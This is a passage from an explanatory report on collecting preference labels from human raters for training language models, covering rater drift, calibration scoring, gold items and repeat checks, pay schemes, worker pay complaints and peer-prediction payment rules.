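Anchor results are harder to interpret for people than for software. Raters may remember the agreed scores, or recognize an anchor and take extra care with it. They can then pass the check while rating everything else carelessly. Regularly replacing some anchors reduces the effect of memory, but the developer needs to keep others long enough to compare scores over time.

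The pattern of disagreement can also suggest a problem with the rubric. In *GANDR* (2026), two people and an automated judge scored 120 legal answers from 1 to 5. The two people agreed almost perfectly, and both gave a 5 to every answer that the judge gave a 4. The researchers blamed the rubric's distinction between those two scores. If only one person had scored these answers higher than the judge, that person's own standard would have been a likelier cause. The judge may also have been too strict.

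A developer that changes its rubric should record which version applied to each score, as *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends for policies that change. Otherwise, a later analyst may mistake a change in the rubric for a change in the raters.

### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a kind of drift that would affect many raters at once. They hypothesise that people under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and take longer to move on to advice. The strain could come from prompts that describe abuse or suicide, or from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same company.

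If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the more validating answer by δ, the overall probability becomes:

P(validating answer preferred) = p + f × δ

Let p be the probability without any strain. If p is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the probability rises to 53%. Collecting more labels from the same workforce doesn't remove the extra 3 points. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they add about 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' scores. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a β of 0.1, as in the first section, those points would multiply an ideally trained model's odds of giving the validating answer over the other by 3.3. This applies to one pair of answers that the reward model fits perfectly. The researchers chose their values of f and δ only for illustration.

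Raters who share conditions may also make similar errors. If 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, they provide only as much independent information as 48 raters. A calibration session wouldn't necessarily help, because raters who share conditions could agree with one another even if their ratings had all shifted in the same direction.

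Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for this effect in two places, one of which is the labels. An auditor would check whether raters' preferences change with session length or the recent share of distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topic, model and rubric. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validating answers will grow with exposure. Stable preferences would count against it. Only developers and their suppliers have the data, so outsiders can't run this test.

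Outsiders can instead examine the models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal. It measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings, and calculates this ratio:

validation-to-redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

An answer with four sentences of validation and one suggesting a coping strategy would score 2.5. The hypothesis predicts high ratios on distressing prompts and ordinary ratios on neutral prompts, whereas a model trained only to sound warm should be warmer on all prompts. It also predicts that affected models will offer support in borderline cases instead of refusing, and that models trained with different groups of raters will differ most on emotional prompts.

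The researchers present all this as conditional and have published only a plan. The evidence that this kind of work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, and they have no direct evidence that strain changed any model's preference labels. Their planned pilot compares three versions of the open model Tulu 3 to test whether the measurements are reliable. It can't show that strain caused any difference it finds, since a developer might deliberately train a model to validate people in distress. To establish a cause, researchers would need detailed records from raters or an experiment that puts some of them under stress, which would require ethical review.

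### Making confidence match accuracy

A rater's stated confidence can help a developer decide how much to trust a label, but only if that confidence is accurate. The developer can check this by grouping the rater's answers by stated confidence and seeing what share of each group is right. A rater who is right on 70 of the 100 answers they were 90% sure about is overconfident.

To reward accurate confidence, the developer can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

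penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that they are right. If they say 70%, their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they say 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. In general, a rater who believes p and says q expects:

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

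Only the second part depends on what the rater says, and it is zero when they report their true belief. Squaring is essential because, if the penalty were just the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the same rater would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and would do better by exaggerating. Even with the Brier score, a small exaggeration adds little to the expected penalty, such as 0.01 for saying 80% instead of 70%.

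A rater can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but their penalty is 0.25 on every question, compared with an average of 0.09 for someone who is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence.

The Brier score also requires a known outcome. A developer can check whether code runs or a drug dose is correct, but usually can't check which of two poems is better. Scoring raters against the majority would reward them for predicting their colleagues' answers. The developer could instead measure how well calibrated raters are on questions with known answers and assume they are equally well calibrated on others, but a doctor who knows the limits of their knowledge of drugs may still be overconfident when judging tone.

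Overconfidence matters when a developer gives confident raters more weight. In the earlier example, Ana's label outweighed Ben's and Carl's because she was right 90% of the time. Suppose that 90% was only Ana's stated confidence, and she is really right 60% of the time, like the other two. The chance that the answer is harmful is then 40% instead of 80%, so a developer who trusts her confidence will choose the label that is probably wrong.

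Jeong and colleagues used confidence more cautiously. They took the majority label where there was one, and in a tie between "neutral" and an emotion they chose the emotion. They added up the raters' confidence scores only for other ties. Of the 752 utterances from people with Alzheimer's disease, 137 still had no label. They didn't measure whether confident raters were more accurate or whether using their confidence improved the labels. The three-day repeat test described earlier suggests that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, but not that they are more likely to be right.

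## How can careful rating be recognised and paid for?

A rater can compare two answers for ten minutes or pick one in five seconds, and the preference label will look the same, so the developer can't see how much care the rater took. Workers have a reason to save effort when nobody can observe it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Employers usually guard against careless work by inspecting it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard with preference labels. An odd label may reflect unusual taste rather than carelessness. Developers can't identify careless raters from the finished model either, because they train it on labels from many raters at once.

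### Gold items, speed checks and spot checks

Gold items are the most common way to catch careless crowdworkers, according to *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022). They can also reveal a steady bias, such as scoring everything too harshly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) relays a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels the rater produces, so a rater who labels 1,000 items would get about 32. If the developer has only a small pool of gold items, raters start to see repeats and flag them, which causes the same problem as recognisable anchor items.

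Gold items therefore need to look like ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this with 90 people hired through Prolific to compare AI answers. Some test items were real pairs with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got every test item right and people who missed at least one differed more in their accuracy on ordinary items when the tests were real pairs. Someone who is skimming can notice an instruction without weighing the answers.

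The researchers used a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, keeping those where its predictions were most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. But these pairs are likely to be easy, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers differed clearly on harder tasks and hardly at all on easy ones. Easy gold items catch people who click at random, but they are less likely to catch a doctor who skims or a rater who knows no medicine. The reward model may also be biased. If it scores longer answers too highly, the longer answer will win in most of the gold items, and a rater who always picks the longer one will pass.

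A speed check flags raters who finish implausibly fast, but they can pass it by leaving the page open while they do something else. Time spent is also related to quality on some tasks but not others. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in an article containing 20, and with 0.17 more correct answers when workers judged whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical. But workers who spent longer transcribing handwriting or accented speech did no better.

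In a spot check, an expert labels a sample of the rater's items, and the developer counts how often the two agree. A careless rater can score fairly well by guessing what experts like, for instance by always choosing the more detailed answer. Raters can also score badly despite taking care, if their taste differs from the expert's.

### How many labels must the developer check?

Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who pays attention to a share η of the items and picks at random on the rest. Suppose the developer wants to tell a rater who attends to 80% of items (η = 0.8) from one who attends to all of them (η = 1). If an expert labels the same items, the chance that they agree on any one of them is:

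P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert favour the same answer. For a single pair, it is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the share of careful raters who would choose answer A and q is the chance that the expert would. The developer averages this over all pairs. If 72% of careful people, including experts, would prefer the same answer in each pair, c is about 0.2. The fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and the other rater 58% of the time.

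The developer can instead show the rater some items twice and count how often the two labels match:

P(rater gives the same label twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

The δ stands for honest inconsistency. An attentive rater who sees a pair again changes their label with probability δ/2. If δ is 0.1, the fully attentive rater matches their own label 95% of the time, and the other rater does so 86% of the time. This gap is much easier to detect than the gap between 58% and 60%.

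A developer can make two mistakes here, passing the careless rater or failing the careful one. To hold the chance of each at 5%, it needs to check roughly this many items, where p₀ and p₁ are the two agreement rates:

n = 2.7 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table applies this to several kinds of check. For gold items, it assumes that an attentive rater always gets them right, so the developer can fail anyone who misses one. The developer needs 29 gold items to bring the careless rater's chance of getting them all right to just under 5% (0.9²⁹).

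| Check | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 1 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with ordinary taste (c = 0.2) | 58% | 60% | about 6,500 |
| Expert who always picks the more popular answer (c = 0.45) | 68% | 72% | about 1,100 |
| Repeated items, steady rater (δ = 0.1) | 86% | 95% | about 110 |
| Repeated items, unsteady rater (δ = 0.64) | 64% | 68% | about 1,900 |
| Gold items with certain answers (c = 1) | 90% | 100% | 29 |

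The researchers' own figures are lower. On three real preference datasets, they estimate that 100 to 500 expert checks would bring the sum of the two error rates down to a reasonable level. But this is the minimum for an ideal test, which could use the true share of people who prefer each answer, and no real expert knows that share. On a fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks would be enough. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them. A developer who could afford that could have the expert do the labelling instead, but would then need some way to check the expert.

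In this model, repeats do better than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. Liu and colleagues expect attentive raters to be steady and set δ at only 0.02 when they simulate pay schemes. But in the three-day test described earlier, people chose the same answer again only 68% of the time. If they were all paying full attention, δ was 0.64, the value used for the table's unsteady rater. Some may have been careless, in which case δ was lower. A developer should measure δ with a few raters it trusts before relying on repeats to judge everyone else.

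### Consistent but careless

A rater who always picks the longer answer will match their own earlier labels every time, compared with 95% for the careful rater in the example above. A developer who paid for self-agreement alone would therefore pay the lazy rater more than the careful one, and would penalise anyone who changed a label after noticing an error the second time. Raters can also recognise a repeated item and copy their earlier choice.

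No single check solves this, but each one covers a weakness in another:

| Way to avoid careful reading | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Repeated items or gold items |
| Always clicking the left-hand answer | Repeats that swap the two answers |
| Always choosing the longer answer | Gold items in which the longer answer is clearly wrong |
| Remembering earlier choices | Repeats that come much later, with the answers swapped |
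| Recognising gold items | A large pool of real pairs that the developer keeps replacing |

Together, these checks also protect honest raters with unusual taste, who might often disagree with an expert but can still pass the gold items and answer repeated items consistently.

A rater could still pass these checks by reading closely only when an answer looks like it might contain a planted mistake, and otherwise choosing by length. The developer could test for this by measuring how well length alone predicts each rater's labels. Some people honestly prefer detail, so a strong link to length is a reason to read a few of the rater's written explanations, but not to withhold pay. These checks cost money because, with both gold items and repeats, the developer pays for labels it already has.

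### A bonus at a threshold or pay that rises with quality?

The developer then has to turn its measurements into pay. Suppose it repeats 100 items and δ is 0.1. It could pay a $100 bonus to anyone whose labels match on at least 80 of them, or pay everyone $1 for each match.

| Share of items the rater attends to | Average number of matches | Average pay with the $100 bonus | Average pay at $1 per match |
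|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5 | $70 | $81.50 |
| 80% | 86 | $96 | $86 |
| 100% | 95 | $100 | $95 |

With the bonus, a rater whose attention slips from 80% to 70% loses $26 on average, but one who raises it from 80% to 100% gains only $4, so most people would settle for being a little above the threshold. Paying for each match rewards every improvement at the same rate.

Raising the threshold to 95 wouldn't fix this, because a fully attentive rater would then miss the bonus 38% of the time through bad luck. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the developer would have to offer them more money to take the job.

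Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how attentive the rater is. Both fall short of it, but the shortfall shrinks as the developer checks more items. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the best threshold bonus and to 1/n for pay that rises with measured quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by 56% with the bonus and by 75% with quality-based pay. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other scheme can improve on the 1/n rate.

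These are rates of improvement, not amounts of money, so a bonus could still be cheaper for a developer who checks only a few items. The result also depends on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that threshold bonuses do best when workers can choose only between a few distinct levels of effort. The model also assumes that raters know the pay rule and how their attention affects the score, which few rating platforms explain in such detail. The analysis covers only choices between two answers, not scores or written critiques.

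### Paying people to correct a model that is usually right

In some projects, a model suggests a label and the rater confirms or corrects it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why better suggestions make careful checking more expensive. Suppose a rater needs at least 10 cents to make checking an item properly worth the effort, and the developer pays for each correct label. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the rater's chance of being paid by 10 percentage points, so the developer has to pay $1 per correct label to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the developer has to pay $10.

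More elaborate schemes can slow this growth in cost but can't stop it. The researchers prove that any payment based only on how many submitted labels are right must grow without limit as the model's errors become rarer. The result covers payment based on ordinary gold items and spot checks, since a rater who accepts every suggestion will nearly always pass them too.

One way to pay for careful rating is to plant errors. If the developer replaces 5% of the model's suggestions with wrong ones and pays $2 for each one the rater corrects, checking an item earns the rater 10 cents on average, however good the model is. The developer can alter a correct suggestion or reuse one of the model's past mistakes. Past mistakes look more natural, but the developer needs a stock of them. If raters can tell which errors were planted, they will correct those and accept everything else. The scheme also assumes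 that raters never change a correct label to a wrong one, though raters who expect planted errors might see errors where there are none.

### Experiments on pay and quality

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when they were paid more, but did not do them any better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel more generously paid than the others did.

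Bonuses for good work had mixed results too. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of the bonus made no difference to quality or effort, but changing it between tasks did. When people did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and quality rose on the second if its bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. The first bonus seems to have set their idea of a good one. As Ho and colleagues point out, even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay of one cent, and the study had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses help at all.

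Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to find typos and offered some of them another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that others had found. These people found 1.3 more typos on average than people with no bonus. Another group, who received the extra $1 however they did, improved by the same amount, which contradicts the 2009 result. But total pay was $1.50 a person with the unconditional $1 and averaged $0.97 with the conditional bonus.

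The researchers suspected that people who got the unconditional $1 worked harder because they feared rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work, which means the worker isn't paid and their approval rating falls. To test this, the researchers promised some workers their base pay if they found just one typo. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Fear of losing pay therefore seems to make people work harder on a task with right answers, but it may lead raters to guess what the client wants when the question is one of taste.

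Further experiments varied the terms of the bonus:

- **Size.** A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across the amounts the researchers tried, each extra dollar went with 1.4 more typos found.
- **Threshold.** Thresholds of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, though the result for 25% could have been due to chance. Asking people to find every typo that others had found didn't clearly help, perhaps because some gave up.
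- **Wording.** People who had to find "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than people who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 typos is also five. The second group didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed higher to be safe.

Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pictures. They did little or nothing for transcription, where spending more time hadn't helped either. People who transcribed handwriting already got 95% of the words right. Those who transcribed accented speech got only 75% right, but a $1 bonus didn't help them make out the words they found unclear. Ho and colleagues advise clients to run a small pilot at a fixed rate to see whether people who take longer do better work, since a bonus is unlikely to help if they don't.

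By that reasoning, a bonus should help more with checking the sources in a long answer than with judging which of two jokes is funnier. It also can't replace expertise. None of these experiments asked people to rate chatbots, and workers who earned 50 cents a task may respond to money differently from lawyers paid $150 an hour.

Better instructions may be a cheaper way to improve ratings. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, gave 307 people different instructions for labelling images. Some got clear rules, comparable to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and others got a vague standard, comparable to a ban on "excessive speed". People with clear rules were 14% more accurate. The researchers also offered some people a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of their £4.50 base pay, which made them only 3% more accurate. The group with both clear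 rules and a bonus did best, getting about 87% of labels right, but took 32% longer per image than the group with neither, which was the fastest.

Image labels have right answers, and people had rules for finding them. The television-violence project showed that precise rules can also lead raters to agree on categories that make little sense to anyone else.

### What current pay rules reward

Much of what outsiders know about pay rules on rating platforms comes from workers' testimony, and the companies might describe the same rules differently. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a friend, R, wrote maths questions for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but about half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. R also earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly,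 even after spending an hour looking for one it couldn't solve. R's first two hours of onboarding were unpaid.

The communications specialist who earned nothing for tasks that ran over time also told Bianet that the client had tripled the number of workers on the project. Her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time unpaid, refreshing the page in the hope of a task. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle a case that included claims about unpaid waiting.

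These complaints are common among the 160 American data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks. Someone paid the survey's median wage of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week would average less than $12 an hour if they also spent eight unpaid hours waiting. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it may have attracted people with grievances.

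The platforms have reasons to be strict. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have made almost $2,000 on Outlier and who complained about other workers trying to "cheat and scam the system". A time limit stops people from billing for hours they didn't work, and a developer has little use for a maths problem that its model can already solve. But each rule also rewards behaviour that the developer doesn't want:

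| Pay rule | What it rewards | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for tasks that run over | Submitting a guess just before time runs out | Checking a doubtful source |
| Lower pay for reviewing than for writing | Moving to writing tasks where possible | Skilled people from becoming reviewers |
| No pay for questions the model solves | Hard questions, but also ambiguous ones and wrong answer keys | Questions that ordinary users would ask |
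| No pay for waiting | Taking any task that appears | Turning down a task one isn't qualified to do |

The time limit works like a threshold bonus with a very large penalty for missing it. At $50 an hour, a rater who finishes a half-hour task in 29 minutes earns $25, while one who takes 31 minutes earns nothing. The items that take longest often need the most care.

The rule about solved questions works badly when reviewing is poorly paid. A question with a wrong answer key will seem too hard for the model, since even a correct solution won't match the key. Reviewers are supposed to catch these errors, but according to R, reviewing a question paid half as much as writing one.

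A developer could keep the incentive to write hard questions while putting less of the risk on the writer. Suppose a question takes an hour to write and the model gets it wrong 40% of the time. Paying $125 for each question the model gets wrong, and nothing for the others, averages $50 an hour. Paying $30 an hour plus $50 for each question the model gets wrong averages the same, but the writer still earns $30 when the model answers correctly. If the model is marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong, the writer gains $50 instead of $125.

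## Can comparing raters with each other make honesty pay?

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. Unlike gold items and expert checks, it doesn't need someone who already knows a good answer.

Paying raters simply for agreeing doesn't work, because they can earn more by not reading. Suppose two raters sort chatbot answers into "good" and "bad", half the answers are good, and each rater is right 80% of the time when they read carefully. If they make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of items on average (0.8² + 0.2²). If both click "good" every time without reading, they will agree on all of them. At $1 per match, each careful rater would earn about $68 for 100 items, while each lazy one would earn $100. The raters don't need to conspire, because "good" is an obvious guess at what a stranger will click.

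### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that uses several items. If both raters have judged item 7, the developer pays a rater $1 if the two agree on it. The developer then compares that rater's answer on item 12 with the other rater's answer on item 30, and deducts $1 if those match. Matches between unrelated items show how often the two would agree by chance. Raters don't know which items the developer will use for the payment and which for the deduction.

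| What both raters do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Read carefully and report the opposite | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |

The average payment equals the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement. It therefore shrinks when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of the chatbot's answers were good, the same careful raters would earn only about 6 cents.

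It also depends on the colleague. If half the items are good, and the two raters are right with probabilities a and b, each earns on average:

pay = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) / 2

A rater who is right 90% of the time earns 32 cents when paired with an equally good colleague, 8 cents with one who is right 60% of the time, and nothing with one who guesses. Suppose a rater values the effort of reading an item carefully at 10 cents. If both raters are right 80% of the time, any stake above $0.56 makes careful reading worthwhile, so the $1 stake is enough. If the colleague's accuracy is only 60%, the stake has to exceed $1.67.

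In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) call this rule "strongly truthful", meaning that honest reporting pays more on average than any other strategy, except that raters who all swap the two labels earn the same. Checking their answers on a few gold items would reveal the swap.

The proof assumes that the items are alike before anyone reads them, that raters care only about money and effort, and that nobody has a stake in the result. The lazy outcome also remains possible. If a colleague always says "good", a rater who starts reading carefully still earns nothing, so neither has a reason to change alone. Economists call this an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues note that peer prediction always has at least one equilibrium in which the reports contain no information. The 2013 rule only ensures that such an equilibrium pays less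 than honesty.

### Scales with more than two answers

The rule can reward dishonesty when two answers are close in meaning. In an invented example, raters choose between "bad", "good" and "excellent", and often disagree about the last two:

| Colleague's answer | Share of all items | Share of items the rater finds excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 23% |
| Good | 28% | 45% |
| Excellent | 22% | 32% |

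When the rater finds an answer excellent, reporting "good" leads to agreement 17 percentage points more often than that label usually does, while reporting "excellent" does so only 10 points more often than usual. A rater who is always honest earns about 22 cents per item, while one who reports every excellent answer as "good" earns 24 cents. If both raters do this, each earns 30 cents.

Shnayder and colleagues proposed the Correlated Agreement mechanism for such cases. It counts two ratings as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict, even if they aren't identical. Here "good" and "excellent" would match, and an honest rater would earn 30 cents. No strategy pays more, and clicking without reading pays nothing. The researchers call this "informed truthfulness". It is weaker than strong truthfulness because a rater who calls every excellent answer "good" also earns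 30 cents. The payments therefore don't help a developer who needs to separate good answers from excellent ones.

The developer has to know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from many ratings. The problem also occurs in real data. Shnayder and colleagues found that the grades students gave each other's work on a large online course platform did not meet the condition that the 2013 rule needs.

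### Asking raters to predict one another

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can work with a single question. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The payment for the answer depends on whether it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of raters find a chatbot's reply offensive, but raters predicted 30% on average (using a geometric mean). Those who called it offensive score ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If the average prediction for "harmless" was 70%, the other 60% of raters, who chose that answer, score ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

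Honest answers score well because people treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's. Someone who is offended expects more people to be offended than the rest of the group does, so they expect "offensive" to be more common than predicted. The argument requires many raters who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how they react to the item. Honesty is then a rater's best strategy if the other raters are also honest. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts unanimity, no answer is more common than predicted and everyone scores zero.

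The same idea can find a correct answer that most people get wrong. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, describe its use on the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, but those who know better expect this, so "no" is more popular than predicted. The drawback is the extra work of making a forecast for every item, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

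### Paying for comparisons

Preference labels violate the assumption that items are alike and independent. If raters prefer answer A to C and C to B, they will probably prefer A to B as well. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this connection in *Carrot and Stick*.

Suppose Maya compares answers A and B, Leo compares B and C, and Priya compares A and C. Leo's and Priya's choices may together imply an order for A and B, and Maya's pay depends on whether she agrees with it:

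| Leo prefers | Priya prefers | Implied order | Maya's pay for choosing A | Maya's pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | A, C, B | $2 | −$2 |
| B to C | C to A | B, C, A | −$2 | $2 |
| C to B | C to A | None for A and B | $0 | $0 |
| B to C | A to C | None for A and B | $0 | $0 |

If A scores one point more than C, and C one point more than B, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that Maya will earn an average of 70 cents per comparison when all three raters are honest. She would average zero if she clicked at random, or if she always picked the left-hand answer and the order was random. The developer could add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes money.

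Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each rater when the others are honest. When all raters are honest, they also earn at least as much as in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. The researchers don't rule out equilibria in which raters use different strategies and earn more, but think those would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if more than half of raters prefer A to C, and more than half prefer C to B, then the majority for A over B must be larger than either of those. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula always meet this condition, but real preferences may not. Chen and colleagues give an example in which raters prefer the best answer to the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one to the worst 90% of the time, but the best to the worst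 only 60% of the time. If each order of the three answers is equally likely, Maya would lose 21 cents per comparison by being honest and gain 21 cents by lying. The rule still works under a milder breach, in which raters prefer the better answer equally often in every pair.

Each comparison of two answers also needs two others, which compare each of those answers with the same third answer. A developer whose dataset has only two answers per prompt must therefore generate more answers and have raters compare them. Chen and colleagues show how to extend any set of comparisons to meet this requirement, though the extended set can be up to six times as large.

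They tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. With the real rankings, more than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount on average, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's choices with random ones. A person also tended to earn less when only their own choices were random. On the music site Last.fm, a related rule rewarded people for matching a friend rather than a stranger on whether they listened to Lady Gaga. It paid 0.37 on average for real answers and almost nothing for random ones.

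Nobody in these tests was paid or knew about the rule, so the results show that real opinions have roughly the structure the rule needs, but they don't show that the money would make people honest. The researchers also chose the sushi group to fit their assumptions. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings, and most had grown up in the same part of Japan. The rule still favoured honesty in further tests on less similar people, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may fail when opinion is polarised. Even in the chosen group, up to a quarter of people who presumably answered sincerely would have earned nothing or lost money. Like an expert spot check, the rule can penalise careful raters who have unusual tastes.

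### When a shortcut pays better than reading

All these rules reward raters for matching each other, and the easiest things to match on may have little to do with quality. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, imagine students who grade essays. A student who reads closely judges the quality correctly 70% of the time. Judging only the writing style is easier, and students get that right 90% of the time. They can always tell whether an essay is long. If half the essays are good on each count, the 2013 rule would pay as follows:

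| What both students judge | Accuracy | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70% | $0.08 |
| Writing style | 90% | $0.32 |
| Length | 100% | $0.50 |

Students who agree to grade by length would earn six times as much as those who read for quality. Even a student acting alone would earn more by skimming. In the example, quality and style go together in 80% of essays, so a student who grades by style while the other honestly grades by quality earns almost 10 cents instead of 8. The strong truthfulness guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes each rater has only one opinion to report.

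Raters of chatbot answers have similar shortcuts. The most common causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified were length and level of detail, so raters clearly notice both. Experts face a further problem, which Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate by asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If the developer compares an expert's answer with a non-expert's, an expert who knows this would earn more by saying Florida.

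One proposed remedy is to ask raters for their own judgement and for a prediction of what someone less careful or less expert would say. The developer then pays more for information that the predicted answer doesn't contain. This assumes that experts know what non-experts think, which is plausible for a common misconception but less so for a specialist who hasn't talked to a beginner in years. Other researchers have suggested checking a random sample of reports against known answers, but an expert has to supply those answers, and peer prediction was meant to remove that need.

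### Scoring written critiques

Two raters who write critiques will almost never use the same words, so a developer can't count matches. Lu and colleagues use a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another:

score = ln(probability of the colleague's review, given this rater's review)

Suppose the model assigns a 2% probability to a colleague criticising a particular step in a proof. If reading the rater's review raises this to 10%, the rater's score goes up by ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6. A rater could get some of that gain by repeating the paper's abstract, so another version gives the model the abstract first. If the abstract alone raises the probability to 8%, the review adds only ln(0.10/0.08), or about 0.2.

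Lu and colleagues prove that honest, careful reviewing is approximately the best strategy if the other reviewer does the same and the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. They acknowledge that the assumption about the model is strong. Similar writing styles could also make one review's wording predictable from another's, even if the reviews shared no insight, so the researchers first had a model summarise each review in a standard format.

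They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, and on reviews of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Average scores fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or swapped the whole review for one of something else. For the papers, they also replaced human reviews with ones by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scores fell with both models, and fell further with GPT-3.5, the weaker one. Giving the scoring model the paper's abstract widened the gap between human and AI reviews.

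These are averages over hundreds of pairs, so they don't show that the score is reliable enough to set one reviewer's pay. The method also undervalues an important flaw that only one reviewer finds, because mentioning it doesn't help predict what the others wrote. The AI reviews came from models released by 2023. A newer model might write reviews that predict a human colleague's comments well, and the method would then pay people for submitting them.

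### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

The few experiments with people have had conflicting results. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gao and others as compelling evidence that participants can settle on uninformative answers. This did not seem to be a problem in another 2014 study, by Faltings and others, possibly because participants had many answers to choose from, which makes it harder to converge on one without doing the task. If so, the risk is greatest for the simple A-or-B choices that developers collect most often. Shnayder and some of the same colleagues also simulated people who gradually learn which strategies earn the most, and found that honesty was more stable under rules that make it the best-paid outcome.

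None of this research describes an AI developer that pays its raters by peer prediction, though developers publish little about their pay rules. Raters would have reason to object to being paid this way, because their earnings would depend on strangers' work and a careful rater could lose money on an item without making a mistake.

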